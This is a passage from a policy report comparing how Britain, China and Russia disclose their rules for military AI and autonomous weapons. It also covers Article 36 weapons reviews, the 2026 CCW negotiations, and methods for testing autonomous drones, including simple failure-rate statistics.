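2. It assesses the risks to everyone the boat could affect, including sailors, civilians and the people it targets. It then gives the project a rating between minor and critical, based on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
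3. The rating determines who must approve. Minor and moderate risks stay with the part of defence that runs the project. Major risks need approval at the level of defence as a whole, for example from its investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.
4. The team defines the conditions in which the software should work, which here might include the sea state and the types of vessel nearby. It looks for new hazards and keeps separate sets of data for training the software, testing it and independently verifying it.
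5. Testers show that the software works across those conditions, including at their limits and in realistic unusual cases. They must also show that it behaves safely when it meets something outside them.
6. Once the boat is in service, staff monitor its surroundings and its performance. After an update they retest the old behaviour as well as the new, because a model can lose earlier abilities when it learns from new data. If the boat acts outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until the right officials have reviewed it.

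Every year, the boards that run the main parts of defence must also send the second permanent secretary a statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

Britain sorts projects by risk, whereas the Pentagon sorts weapons by who picks the target. The British rating measures the risk that remains if all the planned safeguards work. A dangerous weapon whose planned safeguards look convincing could therefore get a moderate rating and not have to go to the top officials under the AI rules. The directive lists AI that produces "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, as deserving special attention, but whether a project is referred upwards still depends on its level of risk. A foreign government therefore cannot assume that a minister or the second permanent secretary has approved every British AI weapon.

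JSP 936 defines an autonomous system but not an autonomous weapon. Under its definition, an autonomous system works from a general goal set by people and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry contrasts this with an automated system, which carries out only actions programmed in advance. A defensive gun that follows fixed rules might therefore count as automated in Britain, even if it selects and fires at targets without an operator.

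The testing rules set no pass marks. The ministry asks for confidence in proportion to the risk and lets each project decide what evidence that takes. This makes sense for a directive that covers both weapons and personnel software, but foreign readers learn only which kinds of test British engineers must run, not how well a weapon must perform in them.

### What Britain keeps back

JSP 936 is also less strict than its many uses of "must" suggest. In a cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to apply it were still in development. Teams that cannot comply must assess the extra risk and plan how they will comply later. Because the directive is public, outsiders can study it. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) goes through its requirements and examines the practical difficulties of applying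 them.

The second part of the directive contains guidance, including the method for rating risks. The public cannot get this part, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory. Readers of the first part can therefore see which official approves a severe risk, but not how the ministry decides that a risk is severe. The ministry also replaced references to some internal policies with a placeholder in the public version, and states there that this does not materially affect the content.

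JSP 936 does not list approved systems. The ministry says a list of acceptable types would be impossible because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. That is a fair reason not to list types of weapon in advance, but it does not explain why the ministry couldn't name particular systems that had passed.

*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, contains what the group believes is the first list of British military AI programmes. The list includes Project Asgard, which aims to give the army AI-enabled strike weapons, and Project Spotter, for military intelligence. The group reports that the ministry refused to give details. Parliament has been a better source for some programmes. Its science and technology office, POST, has described the Digital Targeting Web, a set of connected systems meant to speed up decisions about which enemy threats to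 attack. The first parts were due in 2026.

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised version had appeared by early December. In the meantime the ministry had published other documents, including minutes of its ethics panel and a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook that the ministry's Defence AI Centre also published for people who build or supply AI. These documents are more useful for following how the ministry is organising itself than for learning about weapons.

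The British analysts Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, called for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the ministry puts AI into use. JSP 936 already makes much of the testing mandatory, but outsiders cannot see whether it happens. Cole and Wilkinson also describe an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. JSP 936 requires a Responsible AI Senior Officer to be satisfied that such foreign data meets British policy, and it requires a written statement of assurance. Russia and the British public can both read these requirements, but they cannot tell from the directive whether anyone has written the statement.

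### China's five features

China took part in the CCW talks with a paper in April 2018 that defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
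- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The definition is narrow because a weapon must meet all five criteria. It leaves out weapons like the drones Russia used in an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a group of drones that flew beyond their operators' control. The Russians had trained them to attack fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them. Cole and Wilkinson write that this was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

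The drone was lethal, and from Moffett's account nobody could intervene or call it back. Although it killed the wrong people, it was looking for fuel canisters, so it was not built to kill regardless of target. Its makers had trained it before the attack, and there is no report that it kept learning in flight. It therefore lacks two of the five features in China's definition, and a ban based on that definition would not cover it. Nor would the ban cover Israel's Harpy, which targets only radars and does not learn new abilities on its own.

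It is hard to think of a real weapon that would qualify. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop, that attacked anything and that changed unexpectedly. A state could renounce such weapons without giving up anything it planned to build.

Chinese delegates to the expert group did not see China's definition as narrow, because they expected technology to advance quickly. They said this in interviews with researchers whose journal article finds the definition's threshold "extremely high". *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes the article. If the delegates are right, the definition would matter more in ten years than it does now, but it would still not cover the drones that armies already use.

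China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five features but used them to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which states could ban by treaty. The paper allows for further features. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time.

Some weapons fit neither of China's categories. A radar-hunting drone that cannot receive an order to stop, for example, fails the test for acceptable weapons but does not have all five features of unacceptable ones. China's paper does not explain how such weapons should be treated, although they include many of those that worry other governments.

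### Papers addressed to other governments

China's 2022 paper says that countries should restrain their own research, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life, train those who develop and use it, and "decide on their own specific measures" to carry this out. It does not describe China's own measures or state who approves Chinese autonomous weapons, how engineers test them or whether the army has any.

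The position paper of December 2021 takes the same approach to military AI in general. According to Xinhua (2021), the Chinese state news agency, it was China's first proposal on regulating military AI and covered research, deployment and use. China Daily reports that China asked all countries, especially major ones, to act prudently, keep weapons under human control and build an international mechanism with universal participation. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, saw the paper as an effort by Beijing to present itself as a responsible power.

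China (2025) has since repeated its general principles for military AI in a paper for the CCW parties, which refers back to its earlier papers. In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office released *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on arms control in twenty years, which includes a chapter on security governance in "emerging fields". A white paper carries more political weight than a working paper because it states national policy, but it is not an order to the armed forces.

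### Russia's papers and the 2022 concept

Russia has also tried to shape the definition of lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW. Reaching Critical Will, which archives documents from the talks, lists a 2018 Russian paper on a working definition and the weapons' basic functions. In its papers to the expert group, Russia has defined them as uncrewed machines, other than ammunition, that carry out missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ammunition could be very large, because an attack drone that destroys itself on impact is arguably ammunition. If so, the definition would leave out the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia.

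The Russian defence ministry's 2022 concept on weapons with AI should be more informative, because it concerns what the armed forces themselves do. Russian diplomats have presented it at the CCW. But a concept normally sets out aims and principles and leaves procedures to other orders, so even the full text might not describe how Russia approves a weapon. It is also unclear how much of the supporting detail Russia has published. The answers for Russia are therefore less certain than those for Britain and China.

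| Question | Britain (2022 policy and JSP 936) | China (2022 paper) | Russia (CCW papers and 2022 concept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the armed forces? | JSP 936 does, with room for exceptions | No | The CCW papers do not; the force of the concept is unclear |
| Does it define autonomous weapons? | Partly: autonomous systems in JSP 936, "fully autonomous" weapons in the policy | Partly: five features of "unacceptable" weapons | Yes, but without ammunition |
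| Does it describe approval? | Yes, by level of risk | No | Unclear |
| Does it describe testing? | Yes, without pass marks | No | Unclear |
| Does it disclose systems in service? | Only a denial that Britain has "fully autonomous" weapons | No | Unclear |

### Intentions or capabilities

Western analysts generally treat the Chinese and Russian texts as diplomatic positions rather than rules for soldiers. They can point to how quickly China's position has changed. According to Lawfare, China's 2016 paper supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons like the one on blinding lasers. The April 2018 paper dropped that support, but a few days later the Chinese delegation called for a ban. The Lawfare analyst saw "strategic ambiguity" and a wish to keep options open.

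On 13 April 2018, China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The two announcements do not contradict each other, but a foreign officer who knew only the diplomatic statement would have had a poor idea of what the air force was doing.

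Comparing JSP 936 with a CCW paper is somewhat unfair, because states write CCW papers to influence negotiations. Britain's own diplomatic statements are not orders to soldiers either. The Western criticism is stronger when it concerns omissions, because Britain has published an internal rulebook as well as diplomatic statements, and the Chinese papers contain nothing similar to that rulebook.

Chinese officials and scholars argue that openness about intentions matters more than openness about capabilities, a view they developed mainly in debates about nuclear weapons. A country can publish an exact count of its missiles and still plan to attack, so the count does little to reassure anyone. Disclosure is also riskier for the weaker side, because a stronger rival can use the details to find its weak points or plan a first strike. They say a state should first make clear what its forces are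 for, and can disclose more about them as trust grows.

China's white paper on arms control fits this approach. It describes the country's defence policy as defensive and promises that China "will never seek hegemony or expansion", in a passage quoted by Asia News Network's *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*. Rust (2025) wrote in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that the white paper might disappoint people who wanted more detail about the nuclear arsenal, but that such openness was never likely.

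The usual objection to the Chinese argument is that a promise is easy to make and a government can drop it overnight, while an arsenal takes years to build. The objection is weaker for AI than for missiles, because a software update can also change what a drone does overnight.

But the argument also gives China a reason to publish more than it has. Rules on who may approve an autonomous weapon, and when operators must be able to stop it, are more specific evidence of intentions than a promise never to seek hegemony. Britain published such rules without disclosing how many drones it has or the details of their software. China could justify withholding some rules that expose a weakness, for example if an enemy could learn from them that a drone will turn back when its radio is jammed. But that would hardly justify withholding the name of the office that approves the drone.

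In its 2022 paper, China supported exchanges between states through case studies, scenario workshops and discussion of practice to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons it considers acceptable. In a scenario workshop, officers could explain how they would approve and control an imaginary drone without revealing anything about a real one.

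## Sharing how new weapons are legally reviewed

UNIDIR scheduled four scenario workshops, of the kind China favours, in Geneva during the CCW expert group's August and September 2026 session, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). These workshops use imaginary cases, but some governments also hold reviews of real weapons, required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, that they could share. A neighbouring country that read one would learn how the weapon behaves and what the armed force wants it for.

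### How a review runs

Article 36 covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, so lawyers should review a project while it is being studied and again before troops receive the weapon. The protocol prescribes no method, and each state picks its own reviewers. Since 1978, the Netherlands has used a standing committee, the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use, which gives the defence minister written opinions. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary, describes its work in the *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), a set of articles on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US military academy.

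Suppose a country wants to buy a drone that searches an area for army trucks and attacks any it finds without asking an operator. Its reviewers would first look for a treaty that bans this kind of weapon, and would find none. They would then apply the general rules, which forbid all states from using weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW expert group's drafts add that people must be able to anticipate and limit an autonomous weapon's effects. So the reviewers would need to know how often the drone mistakes a farm truck for an army truck, whether it does worse in snow or at dusk, and how large an area it will search. Some of this information would come from the manufacturer and some from the military's own test and evaluation.

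The reviewers may find that the law permits the drone, forbids it altogether or forbids it in some circumstances. They might approve it for open desert, for example, but not for use near towns. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose such restrictions for weapons that cannot reliably comply with the law in every setting. They also warn that few states have much experience reviewing weapons and that no standard method exists.

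Simple weapons need much less work. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, gives the example of an anti-personnel mine in another article from the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*. The mine works in a simple way and the Ottawa Convention, which bans such mines, defines them briefly, so even basic advice at the time of purchase might be enough. With an autonomous weapon, the lawyers have to study both what it can do and where the military will use it. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog lists 16 elements that states might consider when a review involves AI. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

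Software that only advises people may need a review too. Article 36 applies to "means and methods of warfare" as well as weapons. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued at a UN event in October 2024 that the phrase could cover AI decision-support systems. UNODA's *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024) summarises the discussion. If Boulanin is right, parties to the protocol should be reviewing software like Maven.

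### When the weapon changes

Suppose the manufacturer later retrains the truck-hunting drone so that it also attacks fuel tankers. The lawyers approved only the old software. If the drone learns only in the factory, they can at least examine each new version before it flies. A drone that went on learning in service would be harder to review, because after a few missions it might no longer behave like the one they had approved. In a draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW expert group wanted states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time. ("GGE on LAWS" is the group's UN abbreviation.)

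Lawyers cannot review every software patch, so there has to be a threshold for when a change needs a new review. The December draft asked for one when a change had a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds, selects and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted "significant" removed, and its *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, warned that the word would invite permissive readings. By September the draft said "substantial" instead. Britain and Mozambique preferred "material", which the British delegate called more familiar to people who review weapons, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair adopted "material" the next day. Some delegations wanted to delete the provision, but Ukraine defended it as a safeguard against misuse.

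The drone that learned to attack tankers would need a new review under any of these wordings. An update that made it slightly better at recognising trucks in fog might not, and each government would decide for itself whether to review it. This limits what other countries can learn from a shared review. If a state shared its review of the drone in January, readers in June would not know whether the review still described the drones in service.

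### How many states review their weapons

Most states have a legal duty to review new weapons, but Liivoja wrote in 2024 that only a handful appeared to do so, and that fewer still had published a review. The exact number of states that conduct reviews seems to be unknown. Ukraine told the expert group that some states that have not joined the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. The United States, for example, has not joined the protocol but requires a legal review under Directive 3000.09.

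In 2006 the ICRC published a guide to the legal review of new weapons that, according to Liivoja, remained one of the few public resources on the subject for many years. A SIPRI paper reports on a seminar where states described their experience of reviewing weapons with automated or autonomous features. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it to anyone. In December 2017 SIPRI published a compendium on Article 36 reviews, which included the Dutch commission.

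Practice has improved somewhat since then. Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland have formalized their procedures, that France has issued instructions for its reviewers and that several other states have updated their guidelines. He thinks the debate over autonomous weapons contributed to these changes, although he admits that this is hard to show.

### Procedure, reasoning and result

A government can disclose its review procedure, the reasoning in a particular review, or the result. For the truck-hunting drone, a neighbour would learn from the procedure that a committee of lawyers and engineers examines each weapon before purchase and after material changes. The reasoning would show why the committee thought the drone could tell an army truck from a farm truck, and how the committee interpreted the law. The result would be that the drone is lawful in open country but not near towns.

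Sharing only the result of a legal review would not reassure many people, because a government that approves its own weapon will call it lawful. The result could also be the most dangerous part to disclose. If it restricted the weapon's use in towns, for example, an enemy who knew this could park its trucks in one. The reasoning is more useful to a suspicious reader, who can check whether the review committee considered the obvious problems.

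States have described their review procedures many times, in papers, at seminars and in SIPRI's compendium. The Netherlands has gone much further and publishes its review commission's opinions, with some passages blacked out. Until 2019 the defence ministry treated the opinions as sensitive because they contained operational details and companies' commercial data, although it was willing to share the commission's work with other governments. That year the commission advised the minister to check all its past opinions for possible release. After that check, the advice in 2020 was to release almost all of them and to publish new ones whenever possible. The opinions are now on a government website, in Dutch.

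According to Boddens Hosang, the ministry can withhold information to protect national security, foreign relations or commercial interests, but it first checks whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already made the information public. Officials can put secret performance figures in a classified annex and publish the rest. He argues that the fact that an army owns a weapon is usually less sensitive than how it uses the weapon in a particular operation, and that a review deals only with the former.

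The exception for foreign relations could matter a lot for AI weapons. It covers information that another state has classified and equipment under export restrictions, such as the US arms-trafficking rules. A country that buys drones from the United States may therefore be unable to publish a full review of them, even if it wants to.

The Dutch example shows that a NATO member can publish reviews for years and consider it worthwhile. In Boddens Hosang's judgment, the benefits "far outweigh any concerns or hesitations". States that buy the same weapon can compare their findings with the Dutch ones, and states with no procedure can see how one works. But the ministry mainly wanted accountability and public support at home, and a Dutch law on open government, in force since May 2022, also favoured publication. A review that explains how a drone recognises its targets is harder to publish than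 a review of a rifle cartridge, and neither Boddens Hosang nor Liivoja gives an example of a published opinion on an autonomous weapon.

### Proposals for exchange in Geneva

In 2003, the ICRC was already urging states to share their experience of weapons reviews. The idea came up early in the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2016), a British advocacy group named after the provision, recorded that several states supported exchanging review procedures and then using them to develop common standards or best practices. The Netherlands and Switzerland argued for such exchanges in a joint working paper in 2017, and Argentina and Australia later submitted papers of their own.

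Governments that wanted a ban were suspicious of the emphasis on reviews. According to Liivoja, the states that talked most about reviews were at first those most opposed to new binding rules, so praise for reviews sounded like an argument that existing law was enough. The sceptics also objected that few states carried out reviews, hardly anyone could see them, and each government applied its own interpretation of the law. Sharing reviews would help with the secrecy and might at least expose the differences in interpretation.

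Liivoja thinks states do not have to choose between weapons reviews and a treaty. If they agreed to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable, they would still need weapons reviews to decide whether a particular drone was unpredictable. This seems right, and it means a treaty would give states more reason to exchange reviews, because each would want to know how the others were applying the ban.

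Officials and scholars have gone further outside the formal talks. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe one effort in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). Researchers read every written submission that states made to the talks between 2013 and 2023, and found that positions on weapons reviews had hardly developed. They drew 18 discussion points from the submissions. Experts from governments, universities and industry discussed these in Sydney in March 2023 and expanded them into 30 "elements of possible good practice". The list is the nearest thing to an agreed compendium, but Sanders and Cavdarski call it nascent, and no state has to follow it. They also raise the possibility of a permanent mechanism for exchange.

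Australia's armed forces hosted a second meeting in Sydney in April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that government experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States spent the first day telling each other how their countries review weapons. Governments gave presentations again at a third meeting in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

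Wolf and colleagues describe this sharing as a confidence-building measure, but they also call the participants "like-minded", and Norway does not worry about whether New Zealand's drones are lawful. Meetings like the one in 2024 can improve how the participants review weapons, and the published reports give other governments something to copy, but they do little to reduce suspicion between rivals. The Dutch website is more useful for that because officers from rival states such as Russia can read it without an invitation.

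UNODA planned an online portal where states could share information on legal reviews, which might have reached more countries. An official described the project at UNODA's October 2024 event, and the office expected the portal to open in 2025. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that voluntary exchanges could increase confidence and help states that were thinking of starting reviews. However, countries without the lawyers and engineers to conduct reviews would have none to share. Laurent Gisel, an ICRC official, said that some countries lack the means to conduct reviews at all and called for financial support.

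### From "should" to "must"

The expert group has changed its wording on weapons reviews several times. The first row of the table comes from its guiding principles, the second from its 2023 report and the last two from drafts of its 2026 report.

| Text | Duty to review | Exchange between states | Later changes to a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle, 2019 | States must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, "in accordance with" their obligations | No mention | No mention |
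| Report, 2023 | Reviews "must seek to assess" whether the weapon can be used lawfully | Exchange of best practices "could enhance" reviews | No mention |
| Draft of 18 December 2025 | States "should" conduct reviews | Voluntary exchange "is encouraged", with allowance for security and trade secrets | Check if the impact is "significant" |
| Draft discussed on 2 September 2026 | States "must" conduct reviews, in accordance with their obligations | Voluntary exchange encouraged | Check if the impact is "substantial" |

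The December 2025 draft encouraged states to share "relevant practices", which suggests procedures rather than reviews of particular weapons. States were to bear in mind "national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". These limits are close to the Dutch exceptions, but the Dutch ministry presumes it will publish and has to justify each deletion. Under the draft, a government could disclose nothing and give no reasons.

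Most of the argument was about the duty to review. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". This was odd for parties to Additional Protocol I, whose legal obligations already include reviews. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few participants at an online consultation in January 2026 objected that the text framed a duty as a recommendation. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" because it wanted the whole section to become binding law.

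States outside the protocol had the opposite worry, that a plain "must" would indirectly bind them to Article 36. Ukraine, which favoured the stronger wording, replied that reviews were becoming an international standard whether or not a state had joined the protocol. Some participants in the 2016 talks had argued that customary international law already obliges every state to review its weapons.

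The chair issued another draft on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July. By 2 September, the paragraph on reviews said "must" but tied the word to each state's existing obligations. Britain was willing to keep the duty close to the language agreed in 2019 because it thought the provision's real value was in the next sentence, on voluntary exchange. The British delegate said that sentence could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. On 3 September, the chair presented a new version and said he had amended the paragraph again to deal with "varying national obligations", according to the United Nations transcript.

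By the following evening it had become paragraph 37. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record how it read the paragraph. It would accept "must" only as a reference to duties a state already had, and it did not accept that the text reflected customary law. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript.

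Stop Killer Robots had wanted a duty that applied to every state, but if Türkiye's reading is correct, paragraph 37 creates no new duties. Parties to the protocol must review their weapons, as they have had to since they joined, and other states need to do only what they had already accepted. Türkiye's limits on disclosure are less of a problem, because the December draft had asked states to share their practices, and a state can describe its procedure, or even publish a redacted opinion, without disclosing source code.

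The group adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version dropped references to a weapon's design and development, and to its predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the sentence on voluntary exchange among the cuts, but reviewers in different countries could have used the dropped terms as common headings for comparing autonomous weapons.

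Researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security had argued a few days earlier that losing these labels need not matter much. They said that a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already amounts to requiring predictability. They thought traceability was the least well covered, and suggested that states keep operational logs so they could reconstruct what a weapon had done. Such logs would also give a state firmer evidence when it had to review a weapon again after an update.

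### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted a majority of CCW parties, 70 of 128, in favour of negotiating a treaty. One proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference, on the Monday. Løvold describes how the majority then gave way step by step on the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then "an instrument". At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia held out and both were gone by half past three. The final decision was to "elaborate" an instrument, with its legal force left unsettled.

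A binding protocol could have made exchange a duty, as some other weapons treaties do. In the January consultation, one participant pointed out that the expert group had borrowed an exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions but left out that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations. A protocol with similar obligations might have required each party to report regularly on how it reviews autonomous weapons. Any party can now block such a requirement, and Russia and the United States have both shown that they are willing to resist stronger text.

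Voluntary exchange has better prospects. The group had provisionally agreed on the December clause, and governments that dislike binding rules can accept a clause that only encourages sharing. But such a clause would probably change little, because the countries that attended the Sydney meetings did not need encouragement, and those that have disclosed nothing could continue to withhold information.

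An older rule, Article 84 of Additional Protocol I, may be more useful. As Gisel reminded the UN event in 2024, it already obliges parties to send each other the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the protocol. China and Russia are both parties, so another party could ask either of them for its rules on weapons reviews without waiting for a new instrument. The state asked might reply that its procedure is in an internal order rather than a law or regulation. Article 84 also would not oblige it to disclose the review of a particular weapon.

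## Exchanging methods for testing autonomous systems

Armed forces could make their other disclosures more believable by explaining how they test autonomous systems. For example, a lawyer who approves a truck-hunting drone for open country relies on figures from test engineers. A foreign government reading the legal review has to take those figures on trust unless it knows how the engineers got them. Allies already share some of this information, while rivals have mostly discussed testing in unofficial talks between experts, known as Track 2 dialogues.

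### How engineers test an autonomous weapon

One of these dialogues produced a list of 22 recommended practices in December 2024. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts had worked on it for nearly two years, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, describes most of what a careful military would do with the truck-hunting drone. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

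Before testing starts, the army has to state what the drone should find, where it will operate and how many mistakes are tolerable, because otherwise nobody can say whether it has passed. The experts want testers involved from the beginning of the design, when changes are still easy to make.

Engineers then fly the drone in simulation, where they can run thousands of missions and try events too rare or dangerous to stage. A simulator contains only what its builders thought to include, so the experts ask for a plan that states how closely the simulator must match reality and how engineers will check this. For example, they could fly the real drone over some of the same scenes and compare the results.

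Field trials add real dust, weather and radio problems. The experts recommend testing in conditions as close as possible to actual operations, but accept that a military rarely has much data on enemy equipment and may have to supplement it with synthetic data. The trials should cover the whole system, including its operators, because a stop button is of little use if a tired soldier watching eight drones cannot tell which one to stop.

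In adversarial trials, a "red team" tries to make the drone fail. Its members might hide army trucks under nets, paint farm trucks green, jam the drone's navigation or tamper with its training data. Ordinary trials can miss these failures because no one in them searches for the drone's weak points as an enemy would.

Testing continues after troops receive a drone. The army compares the drone's performance with the original goals and corrects the drone if it falls short. Engineers test it again after an update and before it moves to a different environment, although these tests may be less extensive than the original ones. Experts are especially wary of weapons that keep learning after deployment.

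### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the drone passes over a farm truck in each of 300 trials and never attacks one. Its failure rate might still be above zero. If it attacked 1% of farm trucks on average, the chance of 300 trials without an attack would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

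The general calculation looks for the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean trials would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three divided by 300 gives the bound of 1%, and the engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

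An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate is not very reassuring for a weapon. A drone force with a failure rate just under 1% would attack almost 20 of every 2,000 farm trucks it passed.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Many recognition programs give the same answer every time they process the same picture, so 300 runs on one picture amount to a single trial. Flying 300 times over the same three trucks on one sunny afternoon also provides little evidence of how the system would perform with other targets or in other weather.

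An outsider who hears only "300 trials, no failures" cannot check any of this. The trials may all have taken place in dry desert, and the drone may attack one farm truck in five when there is snow on the ground. If a tenth of the farm trucks it meets in service are in snow, its overall failure rate would be at least 2%, twice the announced bound, even though the testers reported their trials truthfully. If 30 of the 300 trials had been in snow, the testers would almost certainly have noticed the problem, because the chance of no failures in those 30 would have been about 0.1%.

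The neighbouring country therefore needs to know the test conditions. But if the army publishes a complete list of them, an enemy can see that nobody tested the drone in snow. The enemy can then move its own trucks, or stage an incident with civilian ones, when it snows.

The army could reduce this problem by testing more widely, but the number of trials grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each would take 7,200 trials without a failure, and a major software update could make many of the results out of date. An easier compromise would be to publish how the testers choose conditions and how many they cover, without naming the conditions. Readers would then know that testing wasn't limited to the desert, but not which other conditions it covered.

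### What allies exchange

NATO's defence ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Each member country nominates one person to the board, which is responsible for turning NATO's six principles for responsible AI, including reliability and traceability, into practical standards. Its main planned product is a certification standard. According to NATO, this will be a "process standard", so it will cover how a project is run rather than how well a drone must perform. NATO's own bodies will have to comply with it, while national armed forces can choose whether to use it.

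The board began work on the standard in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it to be complete by the end of that year. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion.

NATO has made more visible progress with test sites. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, it planned an alliance-wide system for testing AI, based on the test centres of its accelerator for defence start-ups. That network had grown to 182 centres in 28 countries a few months earlier. In March 2026 a NATO range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first test campaign, but the timeline gives no results. Unlike a process standard, a shared range could let two allies fly their drones over the same ground on the same day, so that they can compare results without wondering whether the conditions differed.

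The US-led AI Partnership for Defense began in September 2020 with 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Israel, Australia and several NATO members, and later grew to 16. Officials use it to compare policies and practice on responsible AI. Its public statements cover principles and cooperation but contain no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much information about testing its members exchange in private.

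Australia, Britain and the United States have tested autonomous systems together through AUKUS, their defence technology pact. In April 2023 they ran a joint trial at Upavon in southern England, in which AI on drones and ground vehicles detected and tracked military targets. The three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in flight. A trial in Australia later that year exposed robotic vehicles to jamming and other interference, and more trials followed in 2024. The public announcements of these trials gave no error rates.

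If engineers changed a model during a flight, the partners would need a fast way to retest it before trusting it with a weapon.

The European Union has detailed testing rules for high-risk civilian AI, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. National defence ministries therefore decide how to test their own weapons. The European Defence Agency published non-binding guidance on trustworthy military AI in a 2025 white paper. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the AI Act could still be a model for military talks, especially its focus on risk and its use of an oversight body that gathers information. Such a body would be useful for testing because it could see the conditions under which a result was obtained and keep them confidential, but governments would have to trust it with their secrets.

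### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The United States has more test experience to share than most countries, but it has cut back the office that checks its tests. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in trials or combat. The director oversees the armed services' tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

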